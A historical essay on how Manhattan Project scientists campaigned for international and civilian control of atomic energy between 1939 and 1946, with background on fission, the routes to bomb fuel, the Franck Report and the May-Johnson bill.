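# Scientists' advocacy for international control of nuclear energy after the Manhattan Project, and its lessons for other dual-use technologies

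## Fission, bomb fuel and the scientists of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs. Two of them destroyed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A few of the project's scientists had been warning since 1944 that the weapon would set off an arms race. After the war, many more campaigned in public for the "international control" of atomic energy, meaning binding international rules or an international authority to govern it. Their most ambitious plan went to the United Nations in 1946 and failed. A weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. Biologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have since sought limits on their own fields, and people who study AI policy now look to the nuclear case for lessons. *International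 Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines those lessons at length.

All the plans of the 1940s depended on a few physical facts, mainly how hard it is to make the fuel for a bomb.

### Fission and the chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom contains protons, whose number determines the element, and neutrons, whose number can vary. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, and about 0.7 per cent, or one atom in 140, is the slightly lighter uranium-235.

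In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found a much lighter element, barium, among the products. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. The pieces weighed slightly less than the original because the missing mass had become energy, in line with Einstein's equation E = mc². Frisch called the process fission. Each fission also releases two or more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's official history, that the chain reaction completely changed the prospects for releasing the energy in the nucleus.

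Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* stays at 1, it runs steadily, as in a reactor. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows, and a single fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation. With *k* = 2, the eightieth generation has 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, fissions, which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235. In a bomb, this takes about a millionth of a second. According to Atomic Archive's *Harold Agnew with the Plutonium Core*, a little over one kilogram of the Nagasaki bomb's fuel fissioned, converting about one gram of mass into energy equal to 21,000 tons of TNT.

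A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape through the surface of a smaller lump. The isotope matters more than the amount. Uranium-238 splits only when a fast neutron hits it, and cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. According to the National Academies, heavy nuclei with an odd number of neutrons, such as uranium-235 and plutonium-239, split even when they absorb a very slow neutron. Such materials are called fissile.

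### Two routes to bomb fuel

The first route is to enrich uranium, that is, to raise its share of uranium-235. Chemistry is no help, since the two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions. Any method has to exploit a difference in mass of little more than one per cent. One of them bends a stream of charged atoms with a magnet, so that the lighter ones curve more sharply, and Gosling reports that a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. The project's answer was size. Its magnets took so much metal that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to stand in for scarce copper. A second plant pushed uranium gas through porous barriers over and over, in a U-shaped complex half a mile long. Engineers also tried spinning the gas in centrifuges, but the machines shook themselves to pieces and the project dropped them in November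 1942. (Centrifuges later became the standard method, in plants far smaller and easier to hide.)

The second route makes a new element, plutonium. Inside a reactor, which the wartime scientists called a pile, uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons from the fission of uranium-235. This produces uranium-239, which decays within days into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium in early 1941 and soon found that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to undergo fission. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them. But the spent uranium is so radioactive that the wartime chemists had to work by remote control from behind thick concrete, in buildings 800 feet long.

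Most of the project's $2.2 billion went into making fuel. Designing the weapons was a smaller but not trivial part of the work. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, like a shell from a gun, and its designers were confident enough in it that it was dropped on Hiroshima untested. The plutonium bomb had to be tested first because it relied on implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium with precise symmetry.

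The fuel offered a way to control the bomb, because making it requires mines and large plants that inspectors can watch. They cannot inspect what another country's physicists know. A system of control would have to watch all of the uranium ore, enrichment plants, reactors and chemical plants that serve the reactors, because a country could make bomb fuel either by enriching uranium or by running a reactor on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment plant.

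Both routes to bomb fuel begin with uranium ore, so controlling the ore seemed an attractive way to keep other countries from making bombs. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, believed that the United States could corner the world's high-grade uranium. In May 1945 he forecast that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, a forecast Zaidi and Dafoe trace to this belief. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

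### From reactor heat to a bomb core

Fission makes heat and plutonium together, so the heat of a reactor gives a fair estimate of its plutonium. The physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak give a rule of thumb in *Megawatts and Megatons* (2002), in a passage that Milan quotes in *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*: a reactor burning natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium-239 per day for each megawatt of heat. The first large reactors stood at Hanford, in Washington State, and OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, gives their design power as 250 megawatts. The core of the Nagasaki bomb weighed 6.19 kilograms, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024). So:

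- 250 megawatts × 1 gram per megawatt-day = 250 grams a day
- 6,190 grams ÷ 250 grams a day ≈ 25 days

Other figures support the estimate. According to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*, one Hanford separation plant was meant to extract about 250 grams of plutonium a day from one ton of irradiated uranium. At that concentration, a single core requires about 25 tons of irradiated uranium. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released days after the bombing of Nagasaki, that producing one gram of plutonium a day corresponds to 500 to 1,500 kilowatts of heat. That range puts the time needed to make enough plutonium for one core at 12 to 37 days.

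The twenty-five-day figure applies to a plant in full operation. A first bomb takes longer because the uranium must spend time in the reactor, cool for weeks, and then go through separation. Operators began loading Hanford's first reactor on 13 September 1944, and the weapons laboratory received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945.

The same calculation shows why civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. In 1942 the planners thought they might need as much as a kilogram of plutonium a day. According to Smyth, a plant making that much would release 500,000 to 1,500,000 kilowatts, on the scale of the Grand Coulee Dam, which was then expected to reach 2,000,000. Hanford discharged all this heat into the Columbia River as waste, whereas a nuclear power station sells the energy and has plutonium left over.

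The one real difference between running a reactor for weapons and running it for power is how long the fuel stays in. Plutonium-239 left in a reactor can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which sometimes splits spontaneously. The neutrons this releases can start a bomb's chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before much of its fuel has split. Weapons producers therefore remove the uranium after two or three months, while power stations leave it in for about three years, according to the World Nuclear Association. The industry body nonetheless advises treating both kinds of plutonium as a proliferation risk. Jones (2018), in *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, goes further and calls it a myth that power-station plutonium is useless for bombs, though its use has limitations. The physics supports Jones, since the National Academies class plutonium-240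 as a nuclear explosive even though it is not fissile. In 1946 some scientists hoped to "denature" bomb fuel by mixing in such an isotope, but this hope proved unfounded. An operator can also remove the fuel early, so inspectors need to know when the fuel leaves and where it goes to tell what a reactor is for. This later became the job of safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections.

Nuclear energy is thus the standard example of a dual-use technology, one whose materials, equipment or knowledge serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Zaidi and Dafoe find that this dual nature shaped the proposals of the 1940s from the start. A ban would have given up the benefits, so the people drafting them looked for a way to govern the technology instead.

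### The project and its compartments

The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and put Groves in charge on 17 September. Groves had overseen building the Pentagon and knew how to push contractors. Three new sites did most of the work. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium. Hanford made plutonium. Los Alamos, on a mesa in New Mexico and led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the bombs. The government took the land by compulsory purchase, and the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* records that some residents had thirty days to leave and that Native Americans lost access to ancestral lands. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people.

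Very few people on the project knew what it was for. Groves compartmentalized the work, so people learned little beyond what their own tasks required. At Hanford only a handful of workers understood the purpose of the plant, according to the Washington Secretary of State, and many employees across the project first learned of the bomb from radio reports of the Hiroshima bombing. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because Groves had agreed to Oppenheimer's proposal for an isolated laboratory where scientists could talk freely with one another. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, observes that Groves thought the scientists' contribution crucial but saw it as one of many components.

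Gosling points out that secrecy also let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Because of this secrecy, scientists who worried about the world after the war could take their concerns only to their superiors, not to Congress, the press or the public.

The fourth important site was the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction there on 2 December 1942, and the laboratory's scientists worked out the principles of the Hanford reactors. The chemical company DuPont then took over construction, and the Chicago scientists became mainly its consultants. Leo Szilard, James Franck and Eugene Rabinowitch all worked in the laboratory, and its shrinking role probably helps explain why organised dissent began there.

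Groves kept command of the American programme until a civilian commission took over in January 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe judge him the most influential person in the programme during those years. He later said he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy since his first weeks in the job.

### International control and the veto

In the 1940s, *international control* could mean anything from a treaty with inspections to an international organisation with powers of its own. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, in which five American consultants set out the boldest official scheme, uses the phrase for the whole problem.

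Any such scheme had to settle who would punish a violator, and the rules of the new United Nations complicated this. The Security Council is the UN body that can order sanctions or military force. Its five permanent members are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Each can block any decision, other than a procedural one, by voting against it, a power known as the veto. If penalties for secret bomb-making had to go through the Council, the great powers, which were the most likely to build bombs, could use the veto to shield themselves.

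### People and dates

Twelve people recur in this history, and Zaidi and Dafoe give short biographies of all but Franck. Their access to power varied. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw war research from Washington, could put a memorandum before the Secretary of War, while Szilard had to circulate petitions.

| Person | Position | Part in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Niels Bohr | Danish physicist, adviser to the British government | Urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to approach the Soviet Union |
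| Leo Szilard | Hungarian-born physicist, Chicago | Helped draft Einstein's 1939 letter; petitioned over the bomb's use in 1945 |
| James Franck | German-born physicist, Chicago | Chaired the committee behind the Franck Report of 1945 |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | Physicist, director of Los Alamos | Supplied most of the ideas in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
| Vannevar Bush | Head of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development | Argued for control in stages |
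| James Conant | Chemist, president of Harvard | Worked with Bush on atomic policy |
| Albert Einstein | Physicist, Princeton; not on the project | Lent his name to the campaign |
| Eugene Rabinowitch | Russian-born biophysicist, Chicago | Co-founded and edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* |
| Dean Acheson | Under Secretary of State | Chaired the 1946 State Department committee on control |
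| David Lilienthal | Former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency | Chaired the committee's consultants |
| Bernard Baruch | Financier | Presented the American plan to the UN |
| Andrei Gromyko | Soviet diplomat | Presented the Soviet counter-proposal |

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 October 1939 | Einstein's letter on uranium bombs reaches Roosevelt |
| 17 September 1942 | Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project |
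| 2 December 1942 | First self-sustaining chain reaction, Chicago |
| 16 May 1944 | Bohr meets Churchill |
| 26 August 1944 | Bohr meets Roosevelt |
| June 1945 | Franck Report |
| 16 July 1945 | First atomic test, New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 24 January 1946 | UN General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission |
| 16 March 1946 | Consultants complete the Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
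| 14 June 1946 | Baruch Plan |
| 19 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan |
| 1 August 1946 | US Atomic Energy Act |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1 November 1952 | First full-scale American hydrogen bomb test |
| 8 December 1953 | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| April–May 1954 | Oppenheimer's security hearing |
| July 1957 | First Pugwash conference of scientists; the International Atomic Energy Agency comes into being |
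| 5 August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty signed |
| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 5 March 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force |

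## Warnings from inside the wartime project, 1939-1945

Scientists first tried to prevent an atomic arms race by keeping the relevant physics unpublished. From 1944, when the bomb looked likely to work, they and a few officials turned to what to tell the Soviet Union and whether to use the weapon on Japan. All of this happened before the public knew the bomb existed.

### Szilard's embargo on fission research

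Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists should share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart (1976) reconstructed these events from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*. He found that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

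News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released, and Szilard asked the people who could measure this to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

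On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the only other one running such an experiment. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission released neutrons. Szilard and his friends then drew up a scheme. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would hold them back and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Fermi agreed to go along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret.

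Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team feared losing priority and the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American press release had also led them to think the key result was already public. They did not expect everyone to honour a pact that seemed to be promoted by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have carried more weight. On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and several of them alerted the British and German governments.

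Szilard had more success limiting publication in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner, at Princeton, to delay one predicting that a reactor would produce the element later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists, unaware of the connection to fission, published the first step towards making that element, and drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, then used his place on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. They agreed, and within weeks physicists were censoring all American fission research without any government order. The war had made scientists more willing to accept secrecy. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

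It is harder to show that the silence slowed Germany. Weart's best example is carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi had found in 1940 that carbon would work. Columbia kept his measurement secret. German physicists decided that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the measurement might have changed the course of the war.

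Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give reason to doubt this. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same absorption figure that Fermi measured. The Germans' problem was that their graphite contained too much boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. By February 1942 the German Army knew about the boron but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans solved the problem with an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to look for impurities sooner, but it would not have given them a source of purer carbon.

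Katja Grace reviewed Szilard's record in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports her verdict as "at best limited or ambiguous success". In its own summary, *New report* (2015), MIRI is somewhat more favorable, concluding that the secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have mattered little because that project fell far behind for other reasons.

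### Bohr's approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr learned of the Anglo-American project only after escaping from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. He joined its British contingent, spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos, and began urging both governments to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to open talks on control while the three countries were still allies.

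Bohr set out his reasons in memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945, and published long extracts in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He expected the bomb to become easier to make. The project had turned out smaller than anyone might have guessed, and its scientists kept finding simpler methods, so other industrial countries would be able to build one too. Bohr therefore thought the West would lose its lead and still face a permanent danger. To prevent a secret arms race, governments would have to open their factories and military preparations to one another, and none would do so without a guarantee of its own security. Bohr hoped that a threat of this size would make such a bargain possible, and that the bargain would improve relations on other matters.

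The approach had to come early because it depended on trust. Before the bomb was ready, the allies could raise the subject "in a spirit of friendly advice". Once other countries were well advanced in their own preparations, the same offer would look like coercion. The first talks need not reveal technical secrets. The allies would only have to ask each government what it would do if the possibilities that physicists had discussed openly before the war came true.

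Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr, who had close friends among Soviet physicists, was certain the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union would not survive the peace as things then stood. It is therefore odd that Bohr also thought an understanding "could hardly fail to result" from early talks. He offered little evidence that Stalin would open Soviet industry to foreigners. Still, a first approach of the kind he described would have risked little, since Stalin already knew about the project from his spies.

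Bohr preferred to work through private contacts. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, were sympathetic but would not back him officially. Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to the President. Frankfurter reported that Roosevelt was impressed and wanted to discuss the matter with Churchill, so Bohr went to London.

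Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 was a disaster, according to Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. The president of the Royal Society had worried that Bohr would fail because of his "inarticulate whisper". Churchill, who was preparing for the Normandy landings, hardly let Bohr explain himself and talked about other things with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bohr tried again six days later with a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), which warned of the coming change in relations between countries. Roosevelt, who saw Bohr on 26 August, was much warmer and promised to take up his ideas with Churchill.

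The two leaders met in September and rejected the proposal. Their note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), written at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, ruled out informing the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and called for enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project.) Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr "ought to be confined". Bohr was under suspicion because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited him to Moscow, an offer he declined in a letter written with the British Secret Service, and because he had discussed the project with Frankfurter, who had no clearance.

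People who knew more about security were less worried. On 22 September Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush and Cherwell whether they trusted Bohr, and both spoke up for him. Bush and Groves agreed the next day that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work. But Bush, the adviser most likely to agree with Bohr, misunderstood his proposal. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) shows that he thought Bohr favoured using the bomb as a threat against Germany and keeping the peace afterwards through British and American control, which was almost the opposite of what Bohr had proposed.

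### The Bush-Conant memorandum

At the same meeting, Roosevelt talked about sharing the bomb with Britain after the war. Bush feared that too close a partnership would damage relations with the Soviet Union, but could not say so in front of Cherwell. The next day, in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he called it extraordinary that the President would settle such matters without his normal advisers. Two days later he complained to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and wrote in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that, in his view, Roosevelt had thought the matter only "part way through".

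Bush and James Conant sent Stimson a full analysis on 30 September. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they estimated that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors would have unimpeded access to laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities in every country. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) notes that they also warned of hydrogen bombs. It cites the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg, who think that the two men wrote the analysis to correct Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly.

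Bush and Conant's estimate was much more accurate than Groves's twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than five years after their memorandum and four years after Hiroshima. Yet neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt. In October Bush wrote to Conant about controlling biological warfare, which they could discuss more openly and hoped to use as a trial run for the rules they wanted for the bomb.

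The argument about secrecy reached Harry Truman on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after Roosevelt's death. Stimson told him that the American lead would almost certainly not last, since many scientists in many countries knew parts of the process. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) expected the weapon to be ready within four months.

### The Franck Report

In early May Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and advisers, to recommend how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, briefed its staff on the committee's findings on 2 June. According to Gosling, the briefing set off a flurry of activity, including the formation of a committee on political and social questions led by James Franck.

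The Chicago scientists' Jeffries Report of 1944 had already called on scientists to work for international supervision of nuclear energy, as the online magazine Inkstick recounts. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), completed on 11 June, went further and tied international control to the decision about using the bomb on Japan. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted it and later credited its emphasis on not using the bomb to Franck and Szilard. The original lists seven committee members. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives the report seventy signers, but that seems to be the number who signed Szilard's later petition.

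The committee first argued that an American nuclear monopoly would not last. British scientists knew almost as much as the Americans, the French could catch up on the basic science quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could repeat the work within a few years. After the war, the project's own scientists would scatter to universities and continue related research. The United States could not monopolize uranium either. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, and it would be rash to assume that it had no large deposits.

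The committee argued that having more bombs would not bring safety either, because a weaker rival might be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs already hidden in American cities. The only defence it could suggest was to disperse the country's industry and population so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. It acknowledged the "staggering difficulties" of dispersal, and described it to show what the country would have to do without an international agreement.

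The Franck Report warned that an arms race would begin no later than "the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The report argued that every great power had reason to want an agreement to prevent nuclear war and that only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States, because few countries would believe a government that had secretly built such a weapon, suddenly used it and then proposed to abolish it.

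The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

Franck and his colleagues also argued that if international control was hopeless, the United States should put off even a demonstration, since it would start the arms race while the American stockpile was small. They admitted that a delay could backfire if Congress cut the funding or information leaked. The argument for delay matters because it appealed to people who cared only about American advantage.

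The committee suggested controlling nuclear energy by rationing uranium ore, which would be simple but would prevent the development of nuclear power. Alternatively, an international board could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium mined. The committee also mentioned denaturing bomb fuel. It insisted that "no paper agreement" would be enough. These were first suggestions, and the committee left the details to statesmen and lawyers.

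The Franck Report's argument was weakest on Japan. Franck and his colleagues doubted that the first bombs would break Japanese resistance, even if dropped on cities, but they did not show that a demonstration would do better. They were mainly concerned with the world after the war, while the officials they wrote to had to end the war first.

### The panel, the poll and the petition

On 16 June the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, responded to the idea of a demonstration. Its members could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report. Rabinowitch remembered a feeling of being behind "a kind of soundproof wall", because one could write or travel to Washington but no reaction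 ever came back.

On 12 July the director of the Chicago laboratory, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists on what to do with the bomb.

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Use it in the most effective military way to bring about a prompt surrender | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 26% |
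| Hold a public demonstration, but make no military use of it | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," was also the vaguest, since it could mean an explosion over open country or an attack on a military base. The poll therefore does not show clearly how many respondents supported or opposed bombing a city, although few wanted military effectiveness alone to decide the matter.

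Meanwhile, Szilard was gathering signatures for a petition to Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified at least until the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and given Japan the chance to accept them. The Nuclear Museum counts 67 signatures at Oak Ridge and 69 at Chicago. Szilard's own name brings the Chicago total to 70, which probably explains the mistaken figure for the Franck Report.

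Groves responded by looking for evidence against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that he wrote to Cherwell, Szilard's former employer at Oxford, to ask about a meeting between the two men. The petition went through official channels but never reached Truman, and it stayed secret until 1961.

### Why the warnings had little effect

By the time the Chicago scientists objected, officials had largely settled on using the bomb. The Interim Committee had recommended dropping it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. In April Groves had told Stimson that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan". Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. In Burr's summary, Gar Alperovitz and Sherwin hold that he made a real choice among several forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that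 the bomb should be used, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one "not to override previous plans".

The evidence for the summer of 1945 favours Bernstein and Norris. Use of the bomb had been less settled a year earlier. In the Hyde Park note, the allies had agreed only that they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it on Japan. Roosevelt asked Bush in September 1944 whether to use the bomb or only threaten to, and they agreed that the question could wait. The scientists at Chicago did not put their case to Washington until June 1945, when planners were already choosing targets.

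Secrecy also kept possible allies apart and policymakers badly informed. Bohr and Bush wanted similar things but never joined forces. Truman did not know about the Hyde Park note when he took office, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

The proposal to approach the Soviet Union had made more headway, so the prior decision to use the bomb does not explain why it failed. Bush and Conant argued for free exchange of information within an international control organisation. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to press ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The Interim Committee tentatively tried to combine nuclear superiority with political agreements. In June, at the urging of Oppenheimer and other scientists, it advised Truman to tell the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it on Japan,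 and perhaps to propose later talks. This was a modest version of what Bohr had asked for.

Truman had a chance to discuss the bomb with Stalin in July 1945, when they met at Potsdam, outside Berlin. But the successful test in New Mexico had hardened Truman's attitude, and Stimson now doubted that international control could work with a police state. On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin and told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not mention atomic energy or future talks. Stalin said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Bohr could not make his case publicly until after the bombing of Hiroshima, when *The Times* of London printed his article on 11 August.

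## The campaign for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, 1945-1946

In the weeks after Hiroshima, scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, mostly to press for international control. They kept quiet in public for two months because, as Szilard wrote in December 1945, the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve". When the government then introduced a bill on the narrower question of who should run atomic energy inside the United States, the associations lobbied against it and stopped it within three months. By August 1946 they had helped to pass a different bill that put civilians in charge, though it included secrecy rules they had opposed.

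### The May-Johnson bill

Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on 3 October 1945. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a general and a private lawyer had drafted it for the War Department with help from Stimson's Interim Committee. A part-time commission would have had custody of all ores, plants, patents and technical information related to atomic energy, while a full-time administrator and a deputy did the daily work. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a thesis that relies on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history of the movement, adds that the commission would have had full power over all fission research, on any scale. Breaking its security rules could have brought ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and passing on information with intent to harm the United States could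 have brought thirty years and $300,000.

The bill allowed but did not require military officers to fill the two full-time posts, so it did not give the Army outright control of atomic energy. But Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago when Szilard brought copies of the bill there, reported that people at the Metallurgical Laboratory expected an Army man as administrator and a Navy man as deputy, with part-time commissioners too busy to restrain them. Petitioners from Chicago and Oak Ridge pointed out that the commission could use its security rules to hide its own decisions from criticism. Szilard and Anderson warned Congress that such rules would keep young people out of the field.

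They were more troubled that the bill contained little on peaceful uses and made no allowance for a future international agreement. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge thought a foreign scientist reading it would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

### Why the senior scientists backed it

Bush and Conant testified for the bill on 9 October, alongside Groves and the new Secretary of War, Robert Patterson. Bush and Conant had both sat on the Interim Committee, so they were defending something close to their own work. They had proposed international control a year earlier and still supported it. Bush argued that in a "nationalistic world" the country needed to be strong, and therefore needed a domestic atomic energy law.

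Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill in a telegram meant for the public. Oppenheimer wanted a law quickly, so that physicists could get back to work and the government would have a basis for negotiating abroad. But his support was lukewarm, and he told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill" and that he did not know whether a commission would use its freedom wisely. Time reported that he insisted total control should not be the "pattern for the future".

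The two sides differed mainly in how far they trusted the government. The senior men had worked with generals and cabinet officers for years. The younger scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge knew the Army mostly through Groves's compartmentalization rules, and they were the most hostile to the bill. At Los Alamos, where people had been free to talk and were loyal to Oppenheimer, the debate was harder to settle. Willy Higinbotham, who chaired the Los Alamos association, told the Chicago scientists in a letter of 16 October that there was "no unanimity of opinion here yet" (quoted in Garisto's article for the American Physical Society).

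Anderson guessed that the senior scientists had been "duped" and had never seen the text. According to an unsubstantiated rumour, Groves had briefed them orally and left out the possibility of military control.

Arthur Compton belonged to neither camp. He refused to sign the telegram because he disliked the security provisions, but he also disliked the lobbying and complained to his brother that "our scientific boys" had confused the issue. He wanted scientists to make clear that they spoke about politics as citizens. Drueding objects that Compton and his colleagues saw nothing wrong with the political advice they themselves gave when invited. The objection is fair, but the problem Compton raised remains, since a physicist's training qualified him to judge how soon another country could build a bomb, not whether it would keep a treaty.

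### How the scientists organised

May had allowed one day of hearings. Szilard, the physicist Edward Condon, the chemist Harold Urey and others protested, and May's committee held a second day on 18 October to hear Szilard, Anderson, Compton and Oppenheimer. By then several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel. At the end of the month, delegates from the main laboratories founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in the city, with a small office and one secretary. Only six of the 23 delegates at the office in November were 35 or older.

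*Atomic Scientists Form Federation* (1945), a wire story in the Manawatu Times, reported that the federation's members included over 90 per cent of the 1,300 scientific workers whose research had produced the bomb, or about 1,200 people. In January 1946, a witness for the federation told senators that he spoke for more than 1,500 of the project's scientists and engineers. Groups had meanwhile formed at universities around the country, and the federation admitted them and changed "Atomic" in its name to "American".

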